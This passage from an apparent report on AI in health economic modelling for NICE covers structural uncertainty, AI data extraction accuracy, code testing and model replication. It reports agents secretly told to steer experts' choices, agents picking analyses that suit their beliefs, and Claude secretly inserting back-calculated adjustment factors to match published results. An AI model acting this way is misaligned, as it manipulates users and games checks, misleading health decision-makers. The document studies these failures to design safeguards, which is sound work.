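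However, an expert who decides with an agent's help may not be deciding independently. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, had secretly told each agent to favour a randomly chosen option. The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

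Analysts who had already expressed a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Writing down the expert's choice in advance is therefore not enough by itself. The team could also require a second person, who has not read the agent's argument, to approve any change. The experiment covered one task with agents set up to persuade, so the influence may be weaker in ordinary work.

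When experts can't agree on a model's structure, they can run several. This used to take a lot of work because each alternative required reprogramming part of the model, so teams usually tried only a few. *Transforming the Assessment of Uncertainty in Health Economic Models Using Generative AI*, by Rawlinson, Vinand and colleagues, describes a system from Estima Scientific that does the reprogramming. For each of two published models, a health economist described alternative health states, assumptions and settings, and supplied criteria for plausible results, such as outside estimates of survival at a given year. The system edited the original model to create each alternative, ran it and checked the result against the criteria.

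It implemented more than 100 modelling approaches across the two models, and two health economists who reviewed the work found it "highly accurate". The 2026 abstract gives no error count and does not report how far the ICERs moved, which a committee would most want to know. The firm was also evaluating its own system. But current language models should be good at programming variants of a working model, and the economists reviewed both the code and the plausibility judgements.

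When AI can produce alternative model structures quickly, it is easier to choose one that gives the preferred result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing beliefs analysed the same survey data on immigration and support for welfare. The 4,392 analyses that passed a review for major errors included both positive and negative effects, and the agents tended to make choices that suited their beliefs. Checking each analysis separately would not reveal this kind of selection. A company could likewise run 100 sound structures and submit the one with the lowest ICER, a concern that also came up at NICE's workshops.

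One protection is to fix the list of possible modelling choices before anyone sees a result. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had one agent list the possible choices behind a published economic or business study and another rule out the invalid ones before any estimates existed. The system then ran the remaining combinations. It did this for ten studies at a median cost of $56 each, so expense is no longer much of a reason to skip this step. If a company submitted the full list with all the results, an assessment group could see where the chosen structure fell among them.

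A committee should not read the share of model structures that favour a drug as a probability. If 80 out of 100 structures put the drug below the threshold, that may only be because somebody included many minor variants of one favourable assumption.

NICE is also moving towards reference models that different appraisals can share, a change that *From Bespoke Models to Shared Infrastructure* examines. With shared models, builders would make fewer structural choices and reviewers would have fewer to check. But a flaw in a shared model would affect every appraisal that used it.

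### The structures nobody proposed

All of these methods depend on somebody thinking of the alternatives. In Rawlinson and colleagues' study, a health economist did this. An agent may produce a long list that still has a systematic gap. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and the same six questions. The agents disagreed widely, often for good reasons. For example, agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it had grown by about 6% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen by almost 5%.

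Yet all 150 estimated change over time by fitting a trend line. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58% of human teams used a method based on relative changes, which no agent tried. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this. Gao and Xiao write that "a specification that no agent proposed casts no vote". A reviewer who read all 150 reports would have seen plenty of disagreement and might reasonably have concluded that the agents had covered the options.

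Using language models from different developers helps somewhat. Of 35 agents running on OpenAI models, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Asking people to write down their own structures before seeing the agents' list should help more, because people's habits differ from the agents'. But human teams leave gaps too. *Modeling in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2025), a review of the British appraisals of lecanemab and the similar drug donanemab, concluded that they had not explored structural uncertainty enough.

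A reviewer can check a hazard ratio against the trial report, but no document lists the correct health states for a model of Alzheimer's disease. Outside data can rule out some structures, such as one that predicts far more survivors at ten years than any patient registry has recorded. Several structures will usually fit the existing data but give different predictions for the years after the data end.

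### Whether a model only has to be fit for purpose

A pragmatic modeller might reply that a decision model doesn't need the right structure, only to be fit for purpose, meaning good enough for the decision, because every such model approximates a future that nobody can observe yet. This argument is no use as a standard of quality in its bluntest form, which holds that any model an agency has used for a decision was fit for that decision by definition. That would mean no agency has ever relied on a bad model.

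Under a better version, a structure is fit if the plausible alternatives would lead to the same decision. By that test, the British lecanemab model may have been good enough to justify rejecting the drug at the assumed price. Even its lowest ICER, £190,000, was more than five times the top of NICE's current range, so a structural error would have had to be very large to change the decision.

The same model could be unfit for negotiating a discount. In the two-state example, the drug would be rejected at a price of £20,000 under all three assumptions about what happens after year five, so the choice between them would not affect that decision. But the assumptions imply different prices at which the drug would just meet a £25,000 threshold: about £6,060, £9,900 and £12,290 a year. In a negotiation, the choice of assumption could therefore roughly double the price the NHS would accept.

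Fitness is therefore a judgement about a particular use, and somebody has to decide what that use is, how much error is tolerable and which alternatives are plausible. Those who decide may have a stake in the result. A company gains little from making its model more rigorous than an agency requires, whereas the agency wants a model that can answer its remaining questions. In the lecanemab exercise, the firm that built the replica also declared it fit for purpose, after seeing that its ICER was 53% too high. An agency could avoid this by agreeing the intended use and the tolerable difference with the company before anyone runs the model.

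## Finding and extracting the model's inputs

After settling the structure of the two-state model, the modeller has to find its four inputs: the yearly risk of death, the hazard ratio, the drug's cost and the utility. Getting a number from the literature into the model usually takes five steps: searching for studies, selecting the relevant ones, extracting the figures, converting them to the model's units and choosing between sources that disagree. Language models can help with all five, but they tend to make different mistakes at each.

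| Step | Typical error by a language model | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Misses a relevant study or relies on old ones | Not in the model, though a second search may find the gap |
| Selection | Rejects a study that should count | In the list of rejected papers, if somebody keeps one |
| Extraction | Leaves a figure out or takes it from the wrong row | When a reader goes back to the source |
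| Conversion | Treats a two-year risk as a yearly one | In implausible results, such as survival far below the trial's |
| Choice of source | Uses one figure and does not mention the others | Only when someone looks for the others |

### Search and selection

People miss studies too. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the search behind a published comparison of treatments for advanced bowel cancer. In their system, several language models screen each trial record and reassess it if their answers differ, and unresolved cases go to people. The system found 17 eligible trials that the published comparison had left out. It missed seven of the 29 trials that the comparison had included, because they were not in ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry the system mainly searched. Six of those seven dated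 from before 2007.

The team also tested selection on more than 2,200 lung cancer trials, which three human reviewers had already classified. A DeepSeek model working alone found 58% of the eligible trials. Five copies of it with different instructions, plus a person who judged about 150 doubtful cases, found 93%. Claude Opus 4.8 alone found 98%, but about a quarter of the trials it accepted were not eligible. Including an ineligible trial is usually a better error than missing an eligible one, because a later reader can still correct it. Three of the authors work for HopeAI, whose language model was also tested.

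Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), who work for the drug company Astellas and a consultancy, report a much worse result in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*. They repeated a review of the costs of pancreatic cancer with a commercial tool, which accepted only 17 of the 61 papers that the human team had included. However, the tool had no function for judging full papers, and the researchers counted a paper as accepted only if the tool found text matching every criterion. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well software built for the task would perform.

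### How often people and language models misread a source

Human data extraction, the baseline for judging AI extraction, is less accurate than one might expect. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found studies reporting error rates of up to 50%. These older studies did not all define an error in the same way, so a direct comparison between people and AI is more useful.

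*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such comparison here, covering 9,341 data items from 63 studies in six ongoing systematic reviews. One group extracted the data by hand. In the other, Claude extracted the data and a person checked them. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced each answer then judged the answers against a reference standard.

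The AI-assisted group got 9.0% of the items wrong and the human-only group 11.0%. Their major error rates were similar, at 2.5% and 2.7%, and AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The language models were Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all long superseded. Newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes before the human check, but the 9.0% was measured after that check, and a better language model does not make the person checking it more attentive.

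Missed items were the most common error in both groups. When the AI-assisted group did extract a value, it was right 99.2% of the time. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, a preprint covering 51,352 data points, found the same pattern. The median accuracy of what the AI extracted was 100%, but the median completeness was 92%. The AI left out more when a study had many subgroups or its findings were not statistically significant. The second tendency is more worrying for a decision model, because leaving out disappointing results makes a drug look better than it is.

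If the language model finds no value for an input, the empty cell at least prompts the modeller to look for one. But if it finds one utility and misses a second for the same input, the decision model runs normally, and no empty cell shows that a value was missed.

Economic data may be harder to extract than clinical data. *Use of Large Language Models to Extract Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Data* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's extraction of 36 variables from 34 cost-effectiveness papers with data that researchers had validated. GPT-4o was right 88% of the time, against 90% for the Tufts registry, an established database of such studies, and the difference was not statistically significant. But GPT-4o did badly on utilities and on the "ratio quadrant", which records whether a treatment adds or saves money and whether it gains or loses health. Misreading the quadrant is a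 serious error because an ICER of £20,000 can describe either a drug that costs £20,000 for each QALY gained or one that saves £20,000 for each QALY lost.

In Wang-Silvanto and colleagues' review, a person compared the tool's extractions with the human team's data and found that 73% of items were correct. About 13% of all items and 25% of cost items were wrong, but the tool did not invent any.

Newer language models still make mistakes when they extract a complicated table in one go. Ren and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for the results of a lung cancer trial. Of the 12 rows, eight contained an error and two were missing. In two subgroups it swapped the median survival of patients on the new drug and patients on chemotherapy, which reversed which treatment appeared to work better. The same language model got the whole table right inside the team's system, which makes it reread the source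 and correct its first answers.

Results vary widely with the task. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence for Data Extraction in Systematic Literature Reviews*, a conference abstract by Mishra, Vats and Wang from the research company ICON, reviewed seven recent studies. One reported that 98.2% of the extracted values were correct, while accuracy on some regulatory and clinical trial tasks was between 37.0% and 66.7%. Results are better on simpler tasks, such as changing the inputs of a finished model to suit a new setting. *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Automate the Adaptation of Excel Health Economic Models*, by Rawlinson's team, reports that language models got 512 of 514 values right when they did this for three Excel models.

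The reference standards are also imperfect. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) used a dataset that people took about a year to extract from 536 papers. They agreed with each other only 74% of the time on average, so when an AI disagrees with such a dataset, the human data may be wrong.

### Converting units and choosing between sources

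Suppose the trial report says that 36% of patients under standard care died within two years. The yearly risk is 1 − √(1 − 0.36), or 20%. If a language model enters 36% as the yearly risk, the ICER falls from £25,764 to £24,480, below a £25,000 threshold. Dividing 36% by two gives 18%, which is also wrong but hardly matters here, because the ICER only rises to about £25,900.

The drug's price can be misread in the same way. If £850 buys a pack that lasts 28 days, a patient needs about 13 packs a year, not 12. The yearly cost is then about £11,090 instead of £10,200, and the ICER rises to about £28,000. A reviewer who looks for "36%" and "£850" in the sources will find both, so confirming that the numbers appear there is not enough to catch either mistake.

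Conflicting sources are harder to handle, because there may be no mistake to find. Suppose one patient survey gives a utility of 0.75 and another gives 0.78. Using the second value lowers the ICER to about £24,770. Trials also report several versions of the same result. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone under the treatment they were assigned, while a per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the plan. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes an automated review system, lists confusing the two among the system's known failures, along with reading the wrong table and picking the wrong main outcome.

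Choosing which estimates to include can be a bigger problem than copying them correctly. *Optimal Inflation Rate* (2026) used language models to collect estimates from 116 economic studies. The economists checked 31 papers row by row and found no transcription errors. When they reran the process on five studies, the main source of variation was which estimates it included.

A modeller can reduce this problem by writing the rules for choosing figures before extraction begins, for example "use the intention-to-treat result with the longest follow-up". *EviStreams* (2026), which tested an extraction platform on four sets of clinical papers, found that the definition of each data field affected quality far more than the choice of language model did. A rule can still select the wrong figure, but a reviewer can see the rule and dispute it.

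### What each control catches

The EviStreams platform shows every extracted value beside the passage it came from, which makes checking much faster. Readers can see when a value is not in the source, and they can spot a value from the wrong row if they check the row and column headings. A reader who only confirmed that the number appears on the page would have approved the swapped survival figures. The display also cannot reveal omissions, because it only shows values that were extracted.

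The person checking an extracted input has to see the source passage itself on the screen, because the language model may invent a page number. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, inserted four random sentences into data from ten documents and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check them. It accepted three of the sentences, and for two of those it cited page numbers where they supposedly appeared. That language model is old, but showing the passage takes no real effort.

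Independent double extraction means that two people, or a person and a language model, extract the same data without seeing each other's answers. It catches both omissions and misreadings, as long as only one extractor makes the mistake. Cochrane, an organisation that sets standards for medical reviews, requires two people to do this for outcome data. In *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer*, Elicit, a commercial tool, was right 81.4% of the time and human reviewers were right 86.7% of the time, but whenever the two agreed, the answer was correct.

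Two language models make a weaker pair because they can get the same fields wrong. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight papers on knee surgery, with 384 fields to fill in total. GPT-5.2 got 25 fields wrong and Gemini 3 Pro got 21 wrong, not counting partly correct answers. Both were wrong on 15 fields, whereas only one or two would be expected if their errors were independent. Some fields are probably hard to read or badly defined, which would cause problems for two people as well.

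Shared errors can also distort studies of data extraction. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is the protocol for a study that will compare the two methods on 100 trials, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The adjudicator will check only the items on which the methods disagree, so the study will not count errors that both methods make.

Recalculating values from the source's own tables catches conversion errors and sometimes errors in the source. Vivekanantha and colleagues report in their abstract that at least one language model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields (365 of 384). The categories in their results table add up to only 339 (88.3%), as do their separate figures for each type of data. Mishra and colleagues repeated the 95% in their review. Checking that figure against the abstract would not have revealed the discrepancy, but adding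 up the table does and takes only a minute.

Recalculation is easier if the language model shows its working. In an example from Cochrane's training material, a paper gave the number of men in each group, and the language model subtracted to get the number of women and explained how it did so. Automatic range checks, which reject a utility above 1 or a negative cost, take even less effort. They would not catch the 36% in the two-state model, because a yearly risk of 36% is possible.

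Restricting a language model to supplied documents prevents most invented references and makes the model less likely to fill gaps from memory. Invented values seem to be fairly rare under these conditions. The company Elicit reports a rate of 1.0% across 5,100 data points, the same as for experienced people. That figure is for its own tool, but Wang-Silvanto and colleagues found no invented values with a different one. However, a model restricted in this way can't point out a better study that nobody supplied.

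Reviewers with little time can concentrate on the values that a system marks as doubtful. In a test on 30 cancer trials, Ren and colleagues' system extracted 804 results and labelled 741 of them high-confidence. Of those 741, 90% were exactly right, compared with only 20 of the other 63. The system also flags values that come from blurred figures or from trials with several versions of their results. If people corrected everything it flagged, about 97% of the results would be right. The remaining 21 errors had no flag, so reviewers could find them only by checking all the values or a random sample.

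### A reference check that nobody made

Looking up a reference is one of the easiest checks, yet professionals still skip it. In July 2025 Deloitte Australia completed a report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) on the system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Tadros and Karp (2025) revealed in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the report cited three academic works that do not exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a Federal Court judgment.

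An academic who studies welfare discovered the errors and contacted a journalist, according to emails DEWR later released. A senior DEWR official asked Deloitte to check every reference only after this. The new version dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. The web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes these changes as "a small number of corrections". Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of the roughly A$440,000 fee, CFO Dive reported.

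This was a policy review, but the technical report behind a decision model has the same kind of reference list. One person spending five minutes on each reference could look up almost 100 in a working day. The check requires no knowledge of welfare law or health economics, and either Deloitte or the department could have done it before publication.

### What a correct reference leaves open

A reference list can pass this check and still lead to a bad decision. In *Updating CMV protocols in lung transplant patients*, Enriquez, Dulanto Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft Copilot to write a protocol for preventing a dangerous viral infection after lung transplants, using only papers listed in the medical database PubMed. One of the researchers confirmed by hand that every reference was real, but the evidence was out of date. Copilot recommended 12 months of preventive treatment for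 patients at intermediate risk, while the hospital's updated protocol gave them nine.

In simulated patients, Copilot's protocol cost an average of $4,740 more per person than the alternatives, though the exact figure should be treated with some caution because Copilot also ran the simulation. A specialist who knew the latest guidelines could have spotted the problem quickly, but someone checking the references would have found no reason to object.

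To check for missing studies, a modeller can list ten relevant studies that experts already know and see whether the search finds them, or compare the results with the evidence in earlier appraisals. Neither method can prove that a search is complete. Both would have helped with the bowel cancer trials, where the human and AI searches missed different trials.

Judging whether a study is sound is a separate task. Dun, Couperus and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, had GPT-4o assess 110 economic studies against a checklist of what such papers should report. Pairs of human reviewers rated its answers and disagreed with each other on 25% of the items. Even a perfect score would mean only that a paper reported every item on the checklist, not that its methods were sound.

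A sound study may also describe the wrong patients. Suppose the utility of 0.75 comes from a trial that accepted only people under 70 with no other illness, while most NHS patients with the disease are older and would score 0.65. With a utility of 0.65, the ICER would be about £29,700. Checking the link to the source, the agreement between two extractors and the arithmetic would not reveal this problem. Someone has to compare the trial's table of patient characteristics with NHS records, and a language model can help with that if anyone thinks to ask. If nobody has measured quality of life in the older patients, the modeller has to get an estimate from clinicians or collect new data.

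## Writing the code and testing it

Code is easier to check than a model's structure or inputs. Experts can disagree for years about the right health states for a disease, and a search can miss the best study without anyone noticing. But once the specification sets out the states, inputs and calculations, a line of code is usually either right or wrong. The script stays the same until somebody edits it, and anyone with a copy can run it and check the results against rules that hold for every model of its type. *Artificial Intelligence to Automate Health Economic Modelling* (Reason, Rawlinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can check a language model's script in the same way as a colleague's, because all the working is in the code.

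Some coding errors are hard to overlook. When Hirst and Yakob had GPT-5.5 rebuild a cancer model, a recursion error (code that keeps referring back to itself) stopped the model from running, and GPT-5.5 fixed it when asked. Errors do more harm when the code still runs and produces a believable ICER, and testing is mainly for finding these errors.

### What the standard tests prove

*TECH-VER* (Büyükkaramikli, Rutten-van Mölken and colleagues, 2019) is a checklist for finding programming errors in health economic models. A reviewer, ideally someone who did not build the model, starts with black-box tests, changing an input and checking whether the result moves as expected, without looking at the code. White-box testing means reading the code line by line, or a spreadsheet cell by cell. This takes longer, so *TECH-VER* recommends it only for the most important calculations and for results that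 nobody can explain. If reading the code doesn't explain a result, the reviewer programs the calculation again and compares the answers.

Most black-box tests check a rule that holds in any correct model. For example, the probabilities of staying in a health state and of moving to each of the others have to add up to 1. If they add up to 0.98, the model loses 2% of the patients in that state every cycle. Passing this test shows that the model accounts for every patient, but not that it moves them to the right states.

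A related test adds up the patients in all the states after each cycle, including the dead, and compares the total with the number who started. This catches errors where the code loses patients or counts them twice even though the probabilities are right, for instance because a formula points to the wrong row. Patient numbers should also never be negative. In the company's model for NICE's appraisal of idelalisib, a lymphoma drug, the assessment group found negative numbers of patients moving between some states. A simple check for values below zero would have found this earlier.

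A health model can conserve its total number of patients and still be badly wrong. In *When LLMs Solve ODEs*, Rushdi studied the numerical solutions that language models produce for systems that change over time. Conservation checks caught catastrophic failures but missed solutions whose timing drifted. Some wrong solutions could also pass trivially, as would a health model in which nobody ever falls ill or dies.

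Extreme-value tests set an input to a value for which the correct result is obvious. For example, nobody should die if the death rate is zero, and there should be no QALYs if all utilities are zero. Tests that change an input are good at finding inputs that the code doesn't use. Büyükkaramikli and colleagues describe a student model in which the cost of a drug should have depended on patients' weight, but the code always used one fixed cost.

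If both treatments have the same effectiveness, side effects, utilities and costs, both arms of the model (the calculations for each treatment) should give identical results. A difference means the code treats one arm differently, for example by discounting only one of them. Swapping the two sets of inputs should also swap the results. Neither test will detect a mistake that affects both arms equally.

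The most demanding test is double programming, in which two people program the same specification without seeing each other's code, then investigate any difference between their results. This can catch almost any programming error unless both people make the same one. Reason and colleagues suggest having a language model write one of the two versions, which would make the test much cheaper.

Two correct versions of a model can give slightly different results if the model simulates individuals using random numbers, because its averages vary from run to run. Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models program the same predator-prey simulation from a full specification. They checked whether each program ran, then compared its output statistically with that of the reference version.

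### An error that most of these tests miss

Suppose a language model writing the code for the two-state model mistakenly halves the yearly probability of death instead of the rate. The drug arm then uses a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.1056, and life expectancy with the drug becomes 0.9 / 0.1, or 9.00 years, instead of 8.47. The drug now adds 5.00 years, or 3.75 QALYs, at a cost of £91,800, so the ICER falls to £24,480, below a £25,000 threshold. *HR-Based Probability Converter*, a guide to a conversion tool for modellers, describes this shortcut as "a common mistake".

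| Test on the drug arm | Correct code | Faulty code | Finds the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of surviving and dying add up to 1 | 0.8944 + 0.1056 | 0.9000 + 0.1000 | No |
| 1,000 patients: alive plus dead after two years | 800 + 200 | 810 + 190 | No |
| No risk of death under standard care | Nobody dies | Nobody dies | No |
| Hazard ratio of 0 | Nobody dies | Nobody dies | No |
| Hazard ratio of 1 | 4.00 years, as under standard care | 4.00 years, as under standard care | No |
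| Utility of 1 | 8.47 life years and QALYs | 9.00 life years and QALYs | No |
| Hazard ratio of 6 | Yearly probability of death 0.74 | Yearly probability of death 1.20 | Yes |
| Monthly cycles instead of yearly ones | Yearly probability stays at 0.1056 | Yearly probability rises from 0.1000 to 0.1051 | Yes |
| Separate calculation by hand | 0.1056 | 0.1000 | Yes |

The faulty code also passes all 11 tests in NICE's *Validation checklist* (2025) that apply to such a simple model. The other three tests don't apply because the model has no ages or side effects.

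Some extreme values reveal the error, but someone has to choose them. Any hazard ratio above 5 gives a probability of death above 1, which is impossible, but few people would test a ratio that high on a drug meant to save lives. A very high death rate reveals the error less clearly. If 99% of patients die each year under standard care, the correct code leaves 10% of those on the drug alive after a year and the faulty code leaves about 50%. However, the expected result in TECH-VER is only that patients die in the first few cycles, and after five years more than 96% have died in both versions.

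The surest check is to calculate this one probability by hand and compare it with the model's. Büyükkaramikli and colleagues recommend reading some calculations line by line, including the one that applies the treatment effect. The reader still has to know that a hazard ratio applies to a rate, or they won't notice the error when the code halves a probability for a drug that halves the death rate. *An Introductory Tutorial on Cohort State-Transition Models in R* (2020) includes code that converts the probability to a rate before applying the hazard ratio, and a modeller could give a language model those lines as a template.

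Changing the cycle length is a useful test because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Splitting the year into months should not change how many patients die in a year. With the faulty code it does, and the ICER rises to about £25,650 if the rest of the calculation stays the same. The shortcut causes little error when the risk in each cycle is small. In one example from *HR-Based Probability Converter*, about 5% of patients die within a year and the shortcut is wrong by about 2 deaths per 10,000 patients. In another, 40% die within two years and it is wrong by 183 per 10,000. A monthly model could therefore contain the shortcut for years without much harm, but the error could become large if someone asks a language model to switch it to yearly cycles.

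People also make the opposite mistake and convert a number they should divide. In NICE's appraisal of pomalidomide, a drug for the blood cancer myeloma, the company needed a weekly figure for patients' use of health services. It treated the yearly figure as a probability and converted it, when it should have divided by 52. The assessment group noticed because its own rough calculation gave a very different answer.

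### What the checklists cover

TECH-VER divides a model into its input calculations, the flow of patients, the results and the uncertainty analysis, and ends with overall checks such as comparing the outcomes with clinical data. The input calculations are easy to overlook because modellers often do them in other software. In NICE's appraisal of secukinumab for a form of spinal arthritis, the statistical analysis that produced the probabilities of responding to treatment contained an error. The assessment group found it when it could not reproduce the analysis, and tests on the model file alone would probably have missed it.

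Büyükkaramikli and colleagues improved their tests by trying them on real models. After running the black-box tests, they read all of each model's code and added or revised a test whenever they found an error the tests had missed. Teams that use language models can do the same. The blogger at Healthy Uncertainty (2026) recorded the errors Claude tended to make and added checks for them to Claude's standing instructions.

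*AdViSHE* (Vemer, Corro Ramos and colleagues, 2015) is a form with 13 questions for the people who built the model, who report what checks they did and where to find the results. Four questions concern the code: whether modelling experts examined it, whether anyone ran it with extreme values, whether anyone followed patients through it, and whether anyone tested its parts separately. Double programming appears only as an example under "other" techniques. Filling in the form took a little over an hour for each of two models. An agency with a few weeks to assess a submission can use the answers to see quickly what still needs checking.

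AdViSHE gives no overall score, because a model could pass and still have a defect, and a score might make people too confident in the model. For example, the modeller who built the faulty two-state model could truthfully report that it had passed extreme-value tests and that someone had tracked patients through it.

Most checklists offer less help with code than these two. *Technical validation of health economic models* examined 30 checklists and found that only eight dealt with technical matters. *The Development of a Model Validation Tool*, from Canada's HTA agency, CADTH, has 18 items on how a model behaves but only two on its coding. Software can do some of the checking. *Automated technical verification of health economic models using a generative AI agent* describes an AI agent that checks models against TECH-VER.

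### How closely language models rebuild published models

Researchers usually test how well a language model programs by having it rebuild a published decision model and comparing the results. In an early study, Reason and colleagues had GPT-4 program two cancer models in R, 15 times each. They found no errors in 14 of the lung cancer scripts and nine of the kidney cancer scripts. The error-free scripts reproduced the published ICERs to within 1%, and the others each took ten minutes or less to correct.

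However, the researchers gave GPT-4 a lot of help. They wrote more than 30 prompts for each model and kept revising them until the results stopped improving. They also simplified one calculation in the kidney cancer model because it had too many steps for a single prompt. The health economist who corrected the errors had also developed the prompts, and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb funded the study and helped design it. But the economist read every line of code, so the study counted the errors in the code itself, while most later studies report only how far the results were from the published figures.

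Newer language models need less guidance. In *Evaluation of Off-the-Shelf Agent-Based AI Tool Claude Code for Rapid Replication*, Imre, Németh and Nagy gave Claude Code a paper and supplement about a Swedish dementia prevention programme. Claude Code produced a working version of the paper's model within an hour for less than $2. In *Validating Generative AI (Claude-in-Excel Add-in) for Building Health Economic Models in Excel*, Gupta, van Rensburg and colleagues had Claude rebuild four published models three times each. The table compares these two studies with three others from 2026.

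| Study | Models | Average deviation | Worst deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl and Grindley | 7 | 0.1% for QALYs, 0.6% for costs, 2.0% for net benefit | 19.0% (net benefit) |
| Imre and colleagues | 1 | 2.1% across seven results | 3.6% (years with dementia) |
| Patel and Cook | 4 | Not reported | Within 10% (ICER) |
| Hirst and Yakob | 2 | 7.3% for extra QALYs in the cancer model | 17.5% (extra QALYs), 18.3% (costs) |
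| Gupta and colleagues | 4 | Not reported | Accuracy of 66% at best for extra QALYs |

Net benefit is the value of the QALYs at a chosen threshold, minus the costs. Like the QALY gain, it can be very wrong even when the totals used to calculate it are nearly correct.

The studies measured different things, so the table can't be used to rank their results. Amdahl and Grindley created four of their seven models themselves. Gupta and colleagues set a harder task, because Claude had to find every input in the papers. Claude's formulas were generally sound, but it got some important inputs wrong and was inconsistent about discounting, cycle length and how patients moved between states. An experienced modeller spent four to eight hours improving the results, until further prompts were no longer worthwhile. Imre and colleagues set a similar task and got much closer to the published figures, but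 only for one model.

In Healthy Uncertainty's *Using the r-hta-markov-replicator Skill; Case Study 1*, the totals were again close to the published figures, but the QALY gain was badly wrong. The blogger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, rebuild an American model of eculizumab, a drug for the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. Total costs and QALYs for both treatments came within 6% of the published figures. But the drug's QALY gain was 0.046 instead of 0.15, which implies an ICER of about $16.5 million per QALY, compared with $5.21 million in the original. The post's ICER of $8.24 million for the rebuilt model is the median from its probabilistic analysis. Claude had examined the difference in QALYs and concluded that an error of about 6% was acceptable. The error made no practical difference for this drug, because both ICERs are far above any threshold a health system would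 use.

### Why a matching answer is weak proof

The faulty two-state model has an ICER only 5% below the correct one. Patel and Cook consider deviations of up to 10% normal when people rebuild each other's models, so by their standard it would count as a success. Its life expectancy with the drug is 6% too high, but much of the error cancels out in the ICER because patients who live longer gain more QALYs and also take the drug for longer. The stricter standard used in Healthy Uncertainty's later experiments would have caught the error, because life years and QALYs had to be within 3% of the published figures, and costs within 5%, for every treatment.

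However, Claude was also using the published results as a target. When a rebuilt model didn't match them, Claude looked for the reason, changed the code and tried again, while the blogger suggested causes and approved the important decisions. In the concluding post, Healthy Uncertainty describes a long process of teaching Claude not to "cheat" by secretly inserting adjustment factors that were back-calculated only to make the results fit.

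Suppose Claude had done this to the faulty two-state model. Multiplying life expectancy on the drug by 0.9413 would turn 9.00 years into the correct 8.47. The QALYs, costs and ICER would then be correct too, because they all depend on life expectancy. The equal-inputs test would expose this factor, since a drug with a hazard ratio of 1 would appear to shorten life expectancy from 4.00 years to 3.77.

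A changed hazard ratio would be harder to find. If Claude changed it from 0.5 to 0.528, the faulty code would again give the published results. It would also pass the equal-inputs test, because the tester replaces the altered value with 1. But for patients with a 40% yearly risk of death under standard care, the ICER would be about £22,700 instead of £24,100. A reviewer could find the change by comparing the hazard ratio in the code with the one in the trial report.

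The blogger did not read the code line by line and says it may contain errors, but argues that matching several results for several treatments protects against a model that only looks right. This is a reasonable argument against coincidence, but it is weaker when the language model has access to the target results and can adjust the code to match them. A single adjustment may also make several results match.

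For a better test, the modeller could give the language model the main published results and withhold those for subgroups and sensitivity analyses. Checking against the withheld results would then probably reveal an adjustment that fits only the main results.

A new decision model has no published results to compare its own with. The blogger later used the same instructions to build five models of invented diseases, in about 15 minutes each. Claude ran the built-in checks on these too, but such checks "will not detect flawed assumptions or inappropriate methods", according to Healthy Uncertainty's *The r-hta-markov-replicator Skill; reflections from pilot test*.

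### Errors in models that people build

A published model may contain mistakes, which a perfect copy would repeat. *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues, 2020) examined the documents NICE published for all 41 single technology appraisals, each covering one medicine, that NICE completed in 2017. Only two of the companies' submissions (5%) had no reported errors. Nineteen had one to four, 16 had five to nine, and four had more than ten. Errors in copying figures and errors in logic each made up 29% of the total, and errors in computation made up 25%.

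All of these models had gone through at least one type of validation. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers could count only the errors that somebody had found and reported. In eight appraisals, an error was important enough for the final document to mention it, and NICE recommended the drug in all eight. NICE knew about the errors when it made these decisions, so the recommendations don't show that the errors were harmless.

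Reason and colleagues got 23 error-free scripts out of 30 from GPT-4, which looks impressive next to these figures, but the scripts covered only the main analysis of models that people had already designed. Companies send NICE complete models with sensitivity analyses. A fair comparison would give people and language models the same new specification, then have reviewers check the code for errors without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

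## Review by human experts

Nearly all the models that companies submitted to NICE in 2017 contained errors that were found later, even though people had already checked the models. Researchers measure how many errors a reviewer normally catches by planting known errors in a spreadsheet or program and counting how many the reviewer finds. Most of this research used business spreadsheets and ordinary software, but health economic models are also spreadsheets or programs.

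### How many errors people find

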